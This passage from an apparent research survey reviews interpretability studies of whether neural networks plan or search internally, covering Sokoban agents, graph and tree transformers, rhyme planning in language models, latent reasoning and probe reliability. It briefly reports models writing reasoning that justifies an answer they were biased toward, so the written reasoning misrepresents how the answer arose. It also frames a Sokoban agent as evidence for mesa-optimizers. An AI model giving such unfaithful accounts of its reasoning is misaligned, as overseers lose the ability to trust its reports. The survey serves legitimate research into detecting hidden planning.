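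The edit had two parts. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to one square at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size:

| Layer edited | Walking: probe direction | Walking: random direction | Pushing: probe direction | Pushing: random direction |
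|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success rates for walking varied widely between sets. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough when there is only one alternative. The probe directions still did much better, especially in the third layer.

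The edit marked only the start of the long route, and the agent had to fill in the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed to follow the long route. This supports the claims that researchers can decode the agent's future moves and that the network uses them. It doesn't show that the agent normally compares routes, because the researchers chose both the alternatives and which one to favor.

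### Which probes control the agent

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on a DRC network that they had trained separately. It has 1.29 million parameters. They used difficult standard puzzles rather than specially designed ones, and they compared how well each probe predicted the future with how well it could be used to change the agent's behaviour:

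| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best-case figure, an edit counts as a success if it worked for at least one of the alternatives tried. For box pushes, the average understates the probe's influence because the network usually did not follow edits that would have trapped the box.

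The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's moves, but gave less control.

The weak control over the agent's moves seems to contradict the 98.8 per cent success rate in Bush and colleagues' walking levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper from Taufeeque's group, suggests that the results differ because the representation of the agent's moves affects its behaviour only when it isn't pushing a box. The agent had no box to push on its way in the walking levels, while the standard puzzles included moves with and without pushing.

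Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step costs it reward. Its decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other comparable moments. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. This suggests the agent walks in circles to gain time for computation.

However, the researchers reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search by their definition, which, like the one given earlier, requires comparing options. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, or several plans represented at the same time. The number of extra steps the agent needed also did not track how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

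### Reading the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* revisits the same network and gives a different answer. The researchers inspected the network's channels instead of training probes. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square, and a channel is one of these activations across the whole board. The researchers concluded that 59 of the 96 channels across the three layers carry parts of the plan. For example, a high value at one square of a "box right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right.

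To check this, they erased the information that the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

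The earlier probes were flawed because they put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan, as well as on the path channels. Editing the path channels gave much better control over the agent's moves than using the probes did (53.2 per cent compared with 20.7 per cent), and slightly better control over box pushes (86.3 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent). The comparison uses the group's own probes from 2024, so it doesn't show how much Bush and colleagues' probes had the same problem.

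### How the network builds a path

The channels made it possible to read the algorithm from the weights. The network updates each square using a small grid of weights, called a kernel, that covers the square and its neighbours. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. The researchers describe five processes:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent by activating path channels on nearby squares.
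2. **Extending.** Other kernels carry this activation to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets add negative values, which keep the path from running through them.
4. **Pruning.** If a path hits a wall, the extending kernels carry the negative value back along it. This weakens the path and lets another route take over.
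5. **Choosing.** When several directions compete at the same square, each one suppresses the others until the strongest wins.

The extending kernels confirm Bush and colleagues' description of bidirectional search. They also encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of a model of the game. The competition between directions conflicts with the 2024 conclusion that the network does not choose between alternatives.

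The researchers tested several of these processes separately. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The researchers tested pruning in a level where a path ran into a wall. Changing the negative values near the wall to positive ones made the network plan a route straight through it. They then made similar edits in 512 levels, at moments when a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edits prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that store moves far in the future, but in only 48.9 per cent for channels that store nearer moves. The researchers suggest that negative values in the channels for nearer moves also serve other purposes, such as choosing between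 directions.

The researchers also used their understanding of the algorithm to repair a failure. The network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, but in larger ones the activations faded before the path was complete. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. There would have been little reason to expect this to work if the account of the kernels were wrong.

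The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points, although the pattern for choosing between directions was clear in most of these networks, not all. In the original network, that pattern emerged after about 19 million of its 2 billion training steps.

### What the Sokoban agent prefers

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but it doesn't seem to measure their length. The researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to complete on the longer path and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. It seems to take whichever path connects first, with activation strength helping to break ties. In an ordinary level, shorter paths usually connect first.

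*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the agent as proof that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. The agent seems to search in the sense defined earlier. It represents competing pieces of path, strengthens those that lead to a target, weakens those that lead to an obstacle, and acts on the strongest. This is evidence for all four claims, including the two about comparing alternatives and choosing between them.

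Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective as well as search. The agent fits the search requirement better than the objective requirement. Its path activations behave somewhat like scores, but its preference for short routes follows from how quickly paths spread and isn't represented anywhere. A researcher looking for the agent's goal in a single place in the network would therefore find only part of it.

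The reconstruction is also incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level can alter the agent's plan in ways the researchers do not understand.

### Merging sets of reachable points

The Sokoban network extends its paths by about one square per layer, but it can continue extending them over many steps. An ordinary transformer has only a single pass, so it needs a faster method if the goal is far away. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar et al., 2025) describes one that small transformers learned.

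Their task uses a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way connections with no loops. The network receives the connections in random order, along with a start and a goal, and has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. According to the researchers, the network stores a set of reachable vertices for each vertex, and each layer enlarges that set by adding the sets stored for the vertices already in it.

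Take an invented graph with two branches:

A → B → C → D → E
A → F → G

The start is A and the goal is E, so the network must choose B rather than F. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the first layer records direct connections, and later layers merge the sets:

| Vertex | Reachable after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, F | B, C, F, G | B, C, D, E, F, G |
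| B | C | C, D | C, D, E |
| C | D | D, E | D, E |
| D | E | E | E |
| F | G | G | G |

In layer 2, for example, B's set contains C, and C's set contains D, so B's set gains D. In layer 3, B's set gains E from C in the same way. E is now in B's set but not in F's, which is enough to choose B.

The sets cover one step after the first layer, two after the second and four after the third. In general, k layers can cover 2^(k−1) steps, so six layers could cover 32. This weakens the argument that a transformer's limited depth prevents it from searching far ahead, at least when it can explore many points in parallel. It also means that a network can search without keeping a list of complete candidate paths.

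### How well the account fits

Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer networks on graphs with up to 41 vertices. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually only one or two steps away. A network trained on these got only 26 per cent right on separate test graphs that required searching five steps ahead. The researchers therefore built a balanced training set in which shortcuts did not help and long searches were as common as short ones. A network trained on this set got at least 96 per cent right at every distance tested, up to 20 steps.

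To find out how the transformer worked, the researchers changed individual attention weights and checked which ones affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important attention operation depended on. Finally, they looked for an unbroken chain of merges through which every vertex on the correct path reached the output.

They found such a chain in 92 to 99 per cent of examples for the network with balanced training, depending on the test set, and in at most 5 per cent for a network with random weights. The method therefore doesn't find the algorithm in every network, unlike the overly flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues tested.

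But finding a chain does not show that it determines the answer. In the network trained on ordinary random graphs, the method found a chain in 88 per cent of the five-step examples, although the network answered only 26 per cent of such examples correctly. The analysis also discards attention operations that don't fit the proposed algorithm. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time. For the accurate network, the account still convincingly describes a large part of the computation.

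The researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size, up to 50 vertices. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task became very small. Larger networks did not clearly help. On graphs with up to 31 vertices, networks with 60.4 million parameters did not reliably master the task with fewer examples than those with 0.9 million. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled as the graphs grew.

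The researchers conclude that future transformers will not solve this task with standard training. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because their largest network was small compared with language models and they tested only a few ways of training. They acknowledge that much larger networks, or a different order of training examples, might overcome the difficulty. The results show that a network with enough layers to carry out a search algorithm won't necessarily learn it in training.

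### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found a different algorithm in another six-layer transformer. The model was trained on 150,000 trees, each with 16 nodes, to find the path from the root to a goal at the end of a branch. It produced the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of unseen trees.

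The network works backwards from the goal. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection, and each later layer can move up one level to the parent of the node it has reached. Five layers can therefore climb five levels. If the goal is further away, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores these partial paths at input positions it no longer needs, and joins them where they overlap.

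The researchers tested the first part of this account by replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level where the head was supposed to be working. If the account is right, this replacement should make no difference, even though the rest of the tree is different. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

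This test is well suited to the problem of correlated features. The two trees differ in many other properties, so a head that relied on one of them would usually pass on the wrong information. For longer paths, the test worked only for the first four layers, so the last two were also doing something else.

Replacing the stored partial paths had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away and hardly any at five, but had a large effect beyond that. We would expect this if the network needs them only when a direct climb doesn't reach far enough. The network also has a fallback heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own, because these are more likely to lead to a distant goal than nodes where the path ends.

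Climbing from the goal is arguably not search, because each node in a tree has only one parent, so there is nothing to choose between. Going down from the root would require a choice at each fork. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical paper on a similar task, describes how a network can use the same asymmetry by following connections from the goal to the root and then reversing the path. Brinkmann and colleagues' network looks ahead, in that it represents future steps and uses them to choose the next one, but the structure of the task lets it avoid comparing alternatives. A good reconstruction can explain how a network solves what looks like a search problem without searching.

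### Mazes

Research on maze-solving transformers has found clearer evidence of how they represent the maze than of how they find a route through it. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can use the activations at a single input position to decode which squares are connected, and that some attention heads follow the maze's layout. The paper leaves identifying the route-finding circuits to future work.

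*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to identify features for individual connections in the maze. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes the resulting map as causal, meaning the network uses it. But a network needs a map whether it compares routes or follows a learned rule at each junction, so we can't tell from these results alone whether it searches.

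### Why reconstruction works best on small networks

Reconstruction handles correlated features better than probing or a single intervention because it requires explaining how each step produces the next. A feature that merely correlates with a path would not explain why a particular kernel extends the path, why a negative value at a wall removes it, or why strengthening the kernels lets the path reach further. A wrong account could explain one of these results by luck, but is unlikely to explain all three.

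The researchers had several advantages, however. Sokoban is played on a grid, and the DRC network keeps separate activations for each square. Methods for finding paths in grids, graphs and trees were also already well known, so the researchers could recognise forward search, backward search or merging when they saw it. There is no comparable list of concepts that a chess network might use to evaluate a sacrifice.

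Size is another obstacle. The researchers could inspect all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand, but the Leela network has 11,520 activations per square across its 15 layers. Saparov and colleagues' method is automatic, but the number of runs it needs grows with the square of the input's length. For a six-layer network with 128 input positions, it must examine about 98,000 attention weights per example and also test many features of the input.

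Reconstructing one network's algorithm also doesn't show what another network has learned. The graph and tree networks were both six-layer transformers that learned to find paths, but the graph network merged sets whose reach could double at every layer, while the tree network mainly climbed one level at a time. Differences in their tasks and some details of their design may explain this. A researcher who looked for one network's algorithm in the other could easily have missed what the second network was doing.

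## Looking for planning inside language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It may search in a written chain of thought, listing several approaches, trying them and settling on one, in which case anyone can read the alternatives. Or it may compare alternatives only in its activations, before it produces the next token. Researchers need internal evidence, of the kind they have looked for in chess networks, only to detect this hidden search.

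Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't rule out hidden planning. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased a model towards a wrong answer and the model then wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases, the model must have had the answer in some form before writing the reasoning.

Language models also have more opportunity for hidden planning than Leela does. Each token takes one pass through the layers, but attention lets later passes read the activations from earlier positions. A model could therefore choose a word in one pass and use that choice in the next ten passes without writing anything about it.

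### Decoding words that come later

Early evidence came from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well later tokens can be decoded from the activations at a single position. For example, the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" should lead to "New York City". The researchers copied the activations at "in" into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model, GPT-J, would still produce the original continuation. They also trained an artificial prompt for this purpose, which predicted later tokens with up to about 48 per cent accuracy when given activations from the middle layers. For the token after next, a baseline based only on which token usually follows which scored 20.1 per cent.

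Part of this accuracy probably comes from GPT-J having learned common phrases. The method also received the word "New" when predicting "York", so GPT-J could compute part of the prediction itself, much as an oversized probe can. The test also used positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The method worked best where the text was easy to predict. Its accuracy for the token after next was 26 per cent when GPT-J was less than 30 per cent confident, but 95 per cent when GPT-J was more than 90 per cent confident.

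Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that predicting a model's future tokens with a probe isn't enough to show that the model plans. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs the same token, or of one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but neither model has to plan.

How much a model's activations reveal about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses activations into a small set of codes and measures how much information the codes carry about later tokens. This information faded within a few tokens when models generated text from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively high when they had to find a path. The difference makes sense because looking ahead is more useful for finding a path, but it doesn't show that the models used the information.

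### Features prepared for later

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons why activations might predict later tokens, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes features that a later token will need, even though they are no use for the current one. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes for the current token that also happen to help with later ones.

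To separate the two, the researchers changed how the model learns. Let ℓⱼ be the error in the prediction at position j. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at position i to reduce

ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

because all the later predictions can read its activations. "Myopic" training keeps only ℓᵢ. Later positions can still read the earlier activations and learn to use what they find, but training gives earlier positions no reason to prepare anything for them. If the myopic model does much worse, pre-caching matters.

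Researchers first built a task that planning ahead makes easier. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a coin flip. On tails it repeats x, and on heads it outputs the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but the task is easy if each earlier position has already computed sin(10x) for its own number, even though that position's output never requires it.

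With ordinary training, the error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often heads came up. With myopic training, it was between 0.97 and 1.26, and 1.26 is the error of a model that always outputs zero. Probes also detected the sine at the position where the network would have to prepare it. So transformers can learn to compute things in advance when a task requires it.

Ordinary text demanded much less. The researchers trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in both ways, and also trained a version that could not read earlier positions at all:

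| Training | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduces the error by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves all but 0.12 of this reduction, so at this size about 94 per cent of the benefit of context doesn't depend on pre-caching. The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but there the researchers started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way.

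A model with a small gap may still look ahead. To write "an accountant", for example, a model has to anticipate "accountant" when it chooses "an" over "a". Myopic training would also reward this, because it helps the model predict the current token. The experiment measures preparation for later positions, so it does not capture this kind of anticipation.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported the best-known case of hidden planning, in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have improvised and found a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might have chosen "rabbit" early and written towards it.

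The researchers broke down the model's activations with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It approximates part of the network's computation using a large dictionary of features. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers tested these features by changing them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the edit changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a feature for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They also tried one such edit at different positions in the prompt of the carrot poem, and it had an effect only at the line break.

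In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) notes that the Anthropic researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems and did not document how strong their edits were. For the other half, the dictionary may have lacked the features, or the model may not have planned. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

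Even so, the results are good evidence for the first two of the four claims. Researchers decoded a future word, and changing it produced, several words later, an ending they had picked in advance.

The evidence that the model compared the candidates is much weaker. It represented "rabbit" and "habit" at once, which a comparison would require. But both words rhyme with "grab it", so a learned rule that activates rhyming words would produce both without evaluating either. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead, but this would also happen if "habit" were the next-strongest association.

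To test whether the model compares candidate words, researchers could change the first line so that "rabbit" still rhymed but made a poor ending, then check whether "habit" became more strongly represented than "rabbit" at the line break and went on to end the line. They would also have to control for simple topic associations, since "carrot" already suggests "rabbit". The published experiments show that the model stores one or more targets and writes towards them, which is look-ahead but not necessarily search.

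### Whether the earlier words fit the plan

Later work requires evidence of both forward and backward planning, as Hanna and Ameisen call them. Forward planning means that a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, and backward planning means that the same representation makes the model choose earlier words that fit. A model asked for the capital of Texas might represent "Austin" before it needs the word, but this would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" before the answer whichever city it represented. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that the representation influence the words leading up to the planned one.

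Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because "accountant" comes after it. All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the examples that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a".

Inside the models, the researchers found features for the planned noun that were active before the article. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in examples the models had got wrong. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too, which suggests that they had the beginnings of the mechanism. Neither edit had much effect on "a", probably because the models choose it by default.

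A feature for "accountant" might favour "an" simply because its direction is similar to that of "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". This is fairly good evidence of backward planning, but over a very short distance. In a separate steering test, the same features often made the models produce the planned noun but seldom its article. The experiments were also less successful on a similar task in Spanish, where the noun determines the choice between "el" and "la".

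The Qwen models mostly seemed to improvise their couplets. The largest produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed attention back to the last word of the first line, and the model retrieved the rhyming sound from there.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the new line and had the steered model complete it. The model produced the new rhyme no more often than when it completed the original line, so the earlier words in the new line did not make the new rhyme any more likely. However,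 in a small minority of couplets, the larger models used features to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from experiments on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over many first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for lines with another. Adding the difference at a single token changed the rhyme of the next line in all the models, although it worked less well in some of those that were worst at rhyming.

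Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by taking the second line out of a poem, removing the line's last word and letting the model fill it in. Without the first line, the model has no reason to rhyme, so it should recover the rhyme more often than chance only if the rest of the second line leads towards it. All the models recovered the rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led towards the original one. The researchers conclude that hidden planning is universal in these models, from 1 billion parameters upwards.

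The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen compared a steered line with the original line while still steering the model towards the new rhyme, and that steering may have been enough to produce the rhyme after either line. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so their test seems better at detecting a weak influence on the middle of the line.

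But their test doesn't show that the model chose an ending before it wrote the middle. The lines used to derive the steering directions may differ in topic and mood as well as rhyme. For example, lines ending in "pain" may be gloomier than lines ending in "wing". If the direction also carries some of that mood, the model might write a gloomy line that naturally ends in "rain" without having chosen that word in advance. To rule this out, researchers could match the first lines for topic and mood.

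### Where open models keep the rhyme

Where an edit works also matters. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so changing its activations is close to changing the word itself. If editing that word leaves the rhyme unchanged but editing the line break changes it, the model must have moved the rhyme information forward before starting the next line. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

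Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared decoding and use at these two positions directly. They trained linear probes to predict the word that would end the second line, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. At the line break, the probes did better as models grew, in all three families tested. They then patched in activations from a line with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. These are the results of patching all layers at once, for four of the models:

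| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the first three models, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but the models didn't use the information there and still took the rhyme from the last word. Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B was the exception, because the Llama model is more than twice as large.

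In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching a single layer at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions. This estimate is based on only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40 to 90 per cent, but steering on a larger set showed the same shift. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90 per cent of the single-layer effect.

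Ma and Rui call the line break a planning site. However, three of the five heads attend almost exclusively to the last word, and patching the feed-forward steps at the line break had no effect. The heads may therefore be copying a rhyming sound to the line break without choosing a word to end the next line. The copied sound would still influence later output, but it is weaker evidence of planning than Anthropic's features for particular words.

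Jacopin tried to reproduce the Anthropic result in four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. He suppressed features for one rhyme and injected a word with a different rhyme, one position at a time. In 247 pairs where the edit had a clear effect, the effect was always strongest at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. An edit there can directly make the model output the word, so the result doesn't show that the model had planned it. The effect was large enough to change the generated text in only two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

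He also edited the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word became the first word 703 times, while the rhyme at the end stayed the same. The edit was strong enough to control the next token, but it didn't act as a plan for the end of the line.

These features may have been the wrong ones. Jacopin found them by looking for features that directly promote a rhyming word, whereas the Anthropic researchers traced back from a finished line to the features that contributed to it. He also ran a test that didn't depend on the dictionary, replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit.

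This makes it unlikely that these models rely on a rhyme stored at the line break. They could still plan later in the line, or read the original rhyme directly from its last word, as Ma and Rui found in most of their models. Jacopin treats his results as a limit on how widely the Anthropic finding applies, not a refutation of it. That seems right given how small his models are.

### Continuous thoughts and breadth-first search

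Writing out a token commits a model to it. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024, avoids this for some or all of a model's reasoning by feeding the activations of the last layer back in as the next input, without first turning them into a token. The model repeats this several times and then answers in words. It takes extra steps, as it would in a chain of thought, but nobody can read them directly.

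These "continuous thoughts" might carry several possible next steps at once. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that Coconut's developers saw this as an implicit breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. In one theoretical version, each thought is the average of the representations of all the points the model can reach by that step. This resembles how Saparov and colleagues' graph networks merge reachable sets.

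The main evidence came from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a chain of connections between invented categories. Hao and colleagues had Coconut switch from continuous thoughts to words partway through, and measured the probabilities of the possible next steps. The pattern looked like a tree search. In other decoding results, one candidate had the highest probability after the first thought, but a second and a third also had some.

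*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that Coconut needs no reasoning tokens to solve ProsQA. If the model found its answers by searching in those tokens, making it answer without them should lower its accuracy. When researchers asked the model to continue in words, it could produce what looked like a search, but it could also answer correctly without the steps that were supposed to contain that search.

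As with any ablation, the effect could be hidden by a backup, with the model searching in its thoughts when it has them and finding the answer another way when it doesn't. But the result removes the main reason to think the decoded search explains Coconut's success. Testing whether the thoughts contribute when present would require a more specific edit, such as replacing one candidate in a thought with another and checking whether the answer changes to match.

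How a model learns to use continuous thoughts seems to affect whether it searches. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* cites concurrent work which found that models trained from scratch to reason this way carry out a parallel breadth-first search on ProsQA, while existing models fine-tuned for it do not. A fine-tuned model may already have other ways to solve the puzzles.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes a "collapse" of Coconut's reasoning pattern and proposes a modified version to reduce it. The modified version raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 34.09 to 41.06 per cent, so the original training probably did not make full use of the latent thoughts.

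### What is known about larger models

There is strong evidence that future words can be decoded from large language models, but more limited evidence that the models use them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, researchers found specific planned words and changed the line the model wrote by editing them. The clearest cases among open models are Gemma-3-27B, which stores a rhyme at the line break, and Qwen-3 14B, which anticipates a noun to choose its article. Haiku's two rhyming candidates are a first step towards the third claim, but the experiments did not show that the model evaluates either one. None of these studies shows that the result of such an evaluation decides what the model writes, which is the fourth claim.

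The most capable models of 2026 may plan more than these models do. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the text supplies the correct next token even when the model has predicted the wrong one. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from the tokens it has already written. If it has written "a", it can't follow with "accountant" without a grammatical error, so it has to finish the sentence another way, and it may learn to choose the noun before the article.

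## Tests narrower than the question

Patching activations at the line break in Qwen3-32B rarely changed the rhyme, but patching them at the last word of the first line usually did. A researcher who tried only the line break might have concluded that no activations from the first line controlled the rhyme. The measurement would have been accurate, but it would have covered only one position in the prompt.

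Kees and janus use the term "effective hypothesis" for the claim that an experiment really tests, which is the original hypothesis plus every assumption the method needs to work. For a linear probe that looks for candidates, the effective hypothesis is that the network proposes candidates in a format the probe can find.

The probe can fail because the network proposes no candidates or because one of the assumptions is wrong. If it succeeds, it may have found the candidates or only a correlated feature. Even in a network that does search, the probe may be reading a correlated feature while the candidates are stored in another form.

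### What one test is worth

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a network searches and that it doesn't. If it searches, there is a 0.3 probability that it does so in the format the test assumes, and the test then detects it with probability 0.9. In every other case, whether the network searches or not, correlated features produce a positive result with probability 0.4. The chances of a positive result are then

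P(positive | search) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55
P(positive | no search) = 0.4

Bayes' rule gives the probability of search after each result:

P(search | positive) = (0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.58
P(search | negative) = (0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.43

Neither result moves the researcher far from the starting probability of 0.5. Settling a question with two equally likely answers takes one bit of information, and this test provides about 0.016 bits on average. Even 60 such tests with independent errors could not settle the question. Repeating the same test on more positions doesn't make the errors independent, because every repetition relies on the same assumption about format.

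The test provides much more evidence about the effective hypothesis, that the network searches in the assumed format. A negative result lowers the probability of this hypothesis from 0.15 to about 0.03. The researcher can reasonably abandon that specific idea, but has learned very little about whether the network searches at all.

Of 1,000 experiments like this one, 475 would be positive on average. In 135 of those, the test would have detected search in the assumed format. In another 140 the network would search in some other format, and in the remaining 200 it would not search at all. In these last two groups, which make up 72 per cent of the positive results, the test would be responding to a correlated feature.

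Changing the numbers shows what would improve the test:

| Version of the test | Probability of search after a positive | After a negative | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.016 bits |
| Correlated features give a positive only 5% of the time | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.088 bits |
| Search always takes the assumed format | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.21 bits |

Better controls for correlated features make a positive result much more convincing but barely strengthen a negative one. To learn more from a negative result, researchers have to test for more of the formats that search could take.

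### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a probe assuming the wrong format comes from a network that plays Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game.

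Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy whose training data left out all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

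Othello-GPT learned to play legal moves rather than good ones, so it did not need to search. It is a useful test case because the list of moves determines the correct board. To test whether the network also worked out the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, only somewhat better than the 27 per cent they achieved on a network with random weights. Using a small neural network as the probe brought the error down to 1.7 per cent, but on the random network it did hardly any better than a linear probe. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

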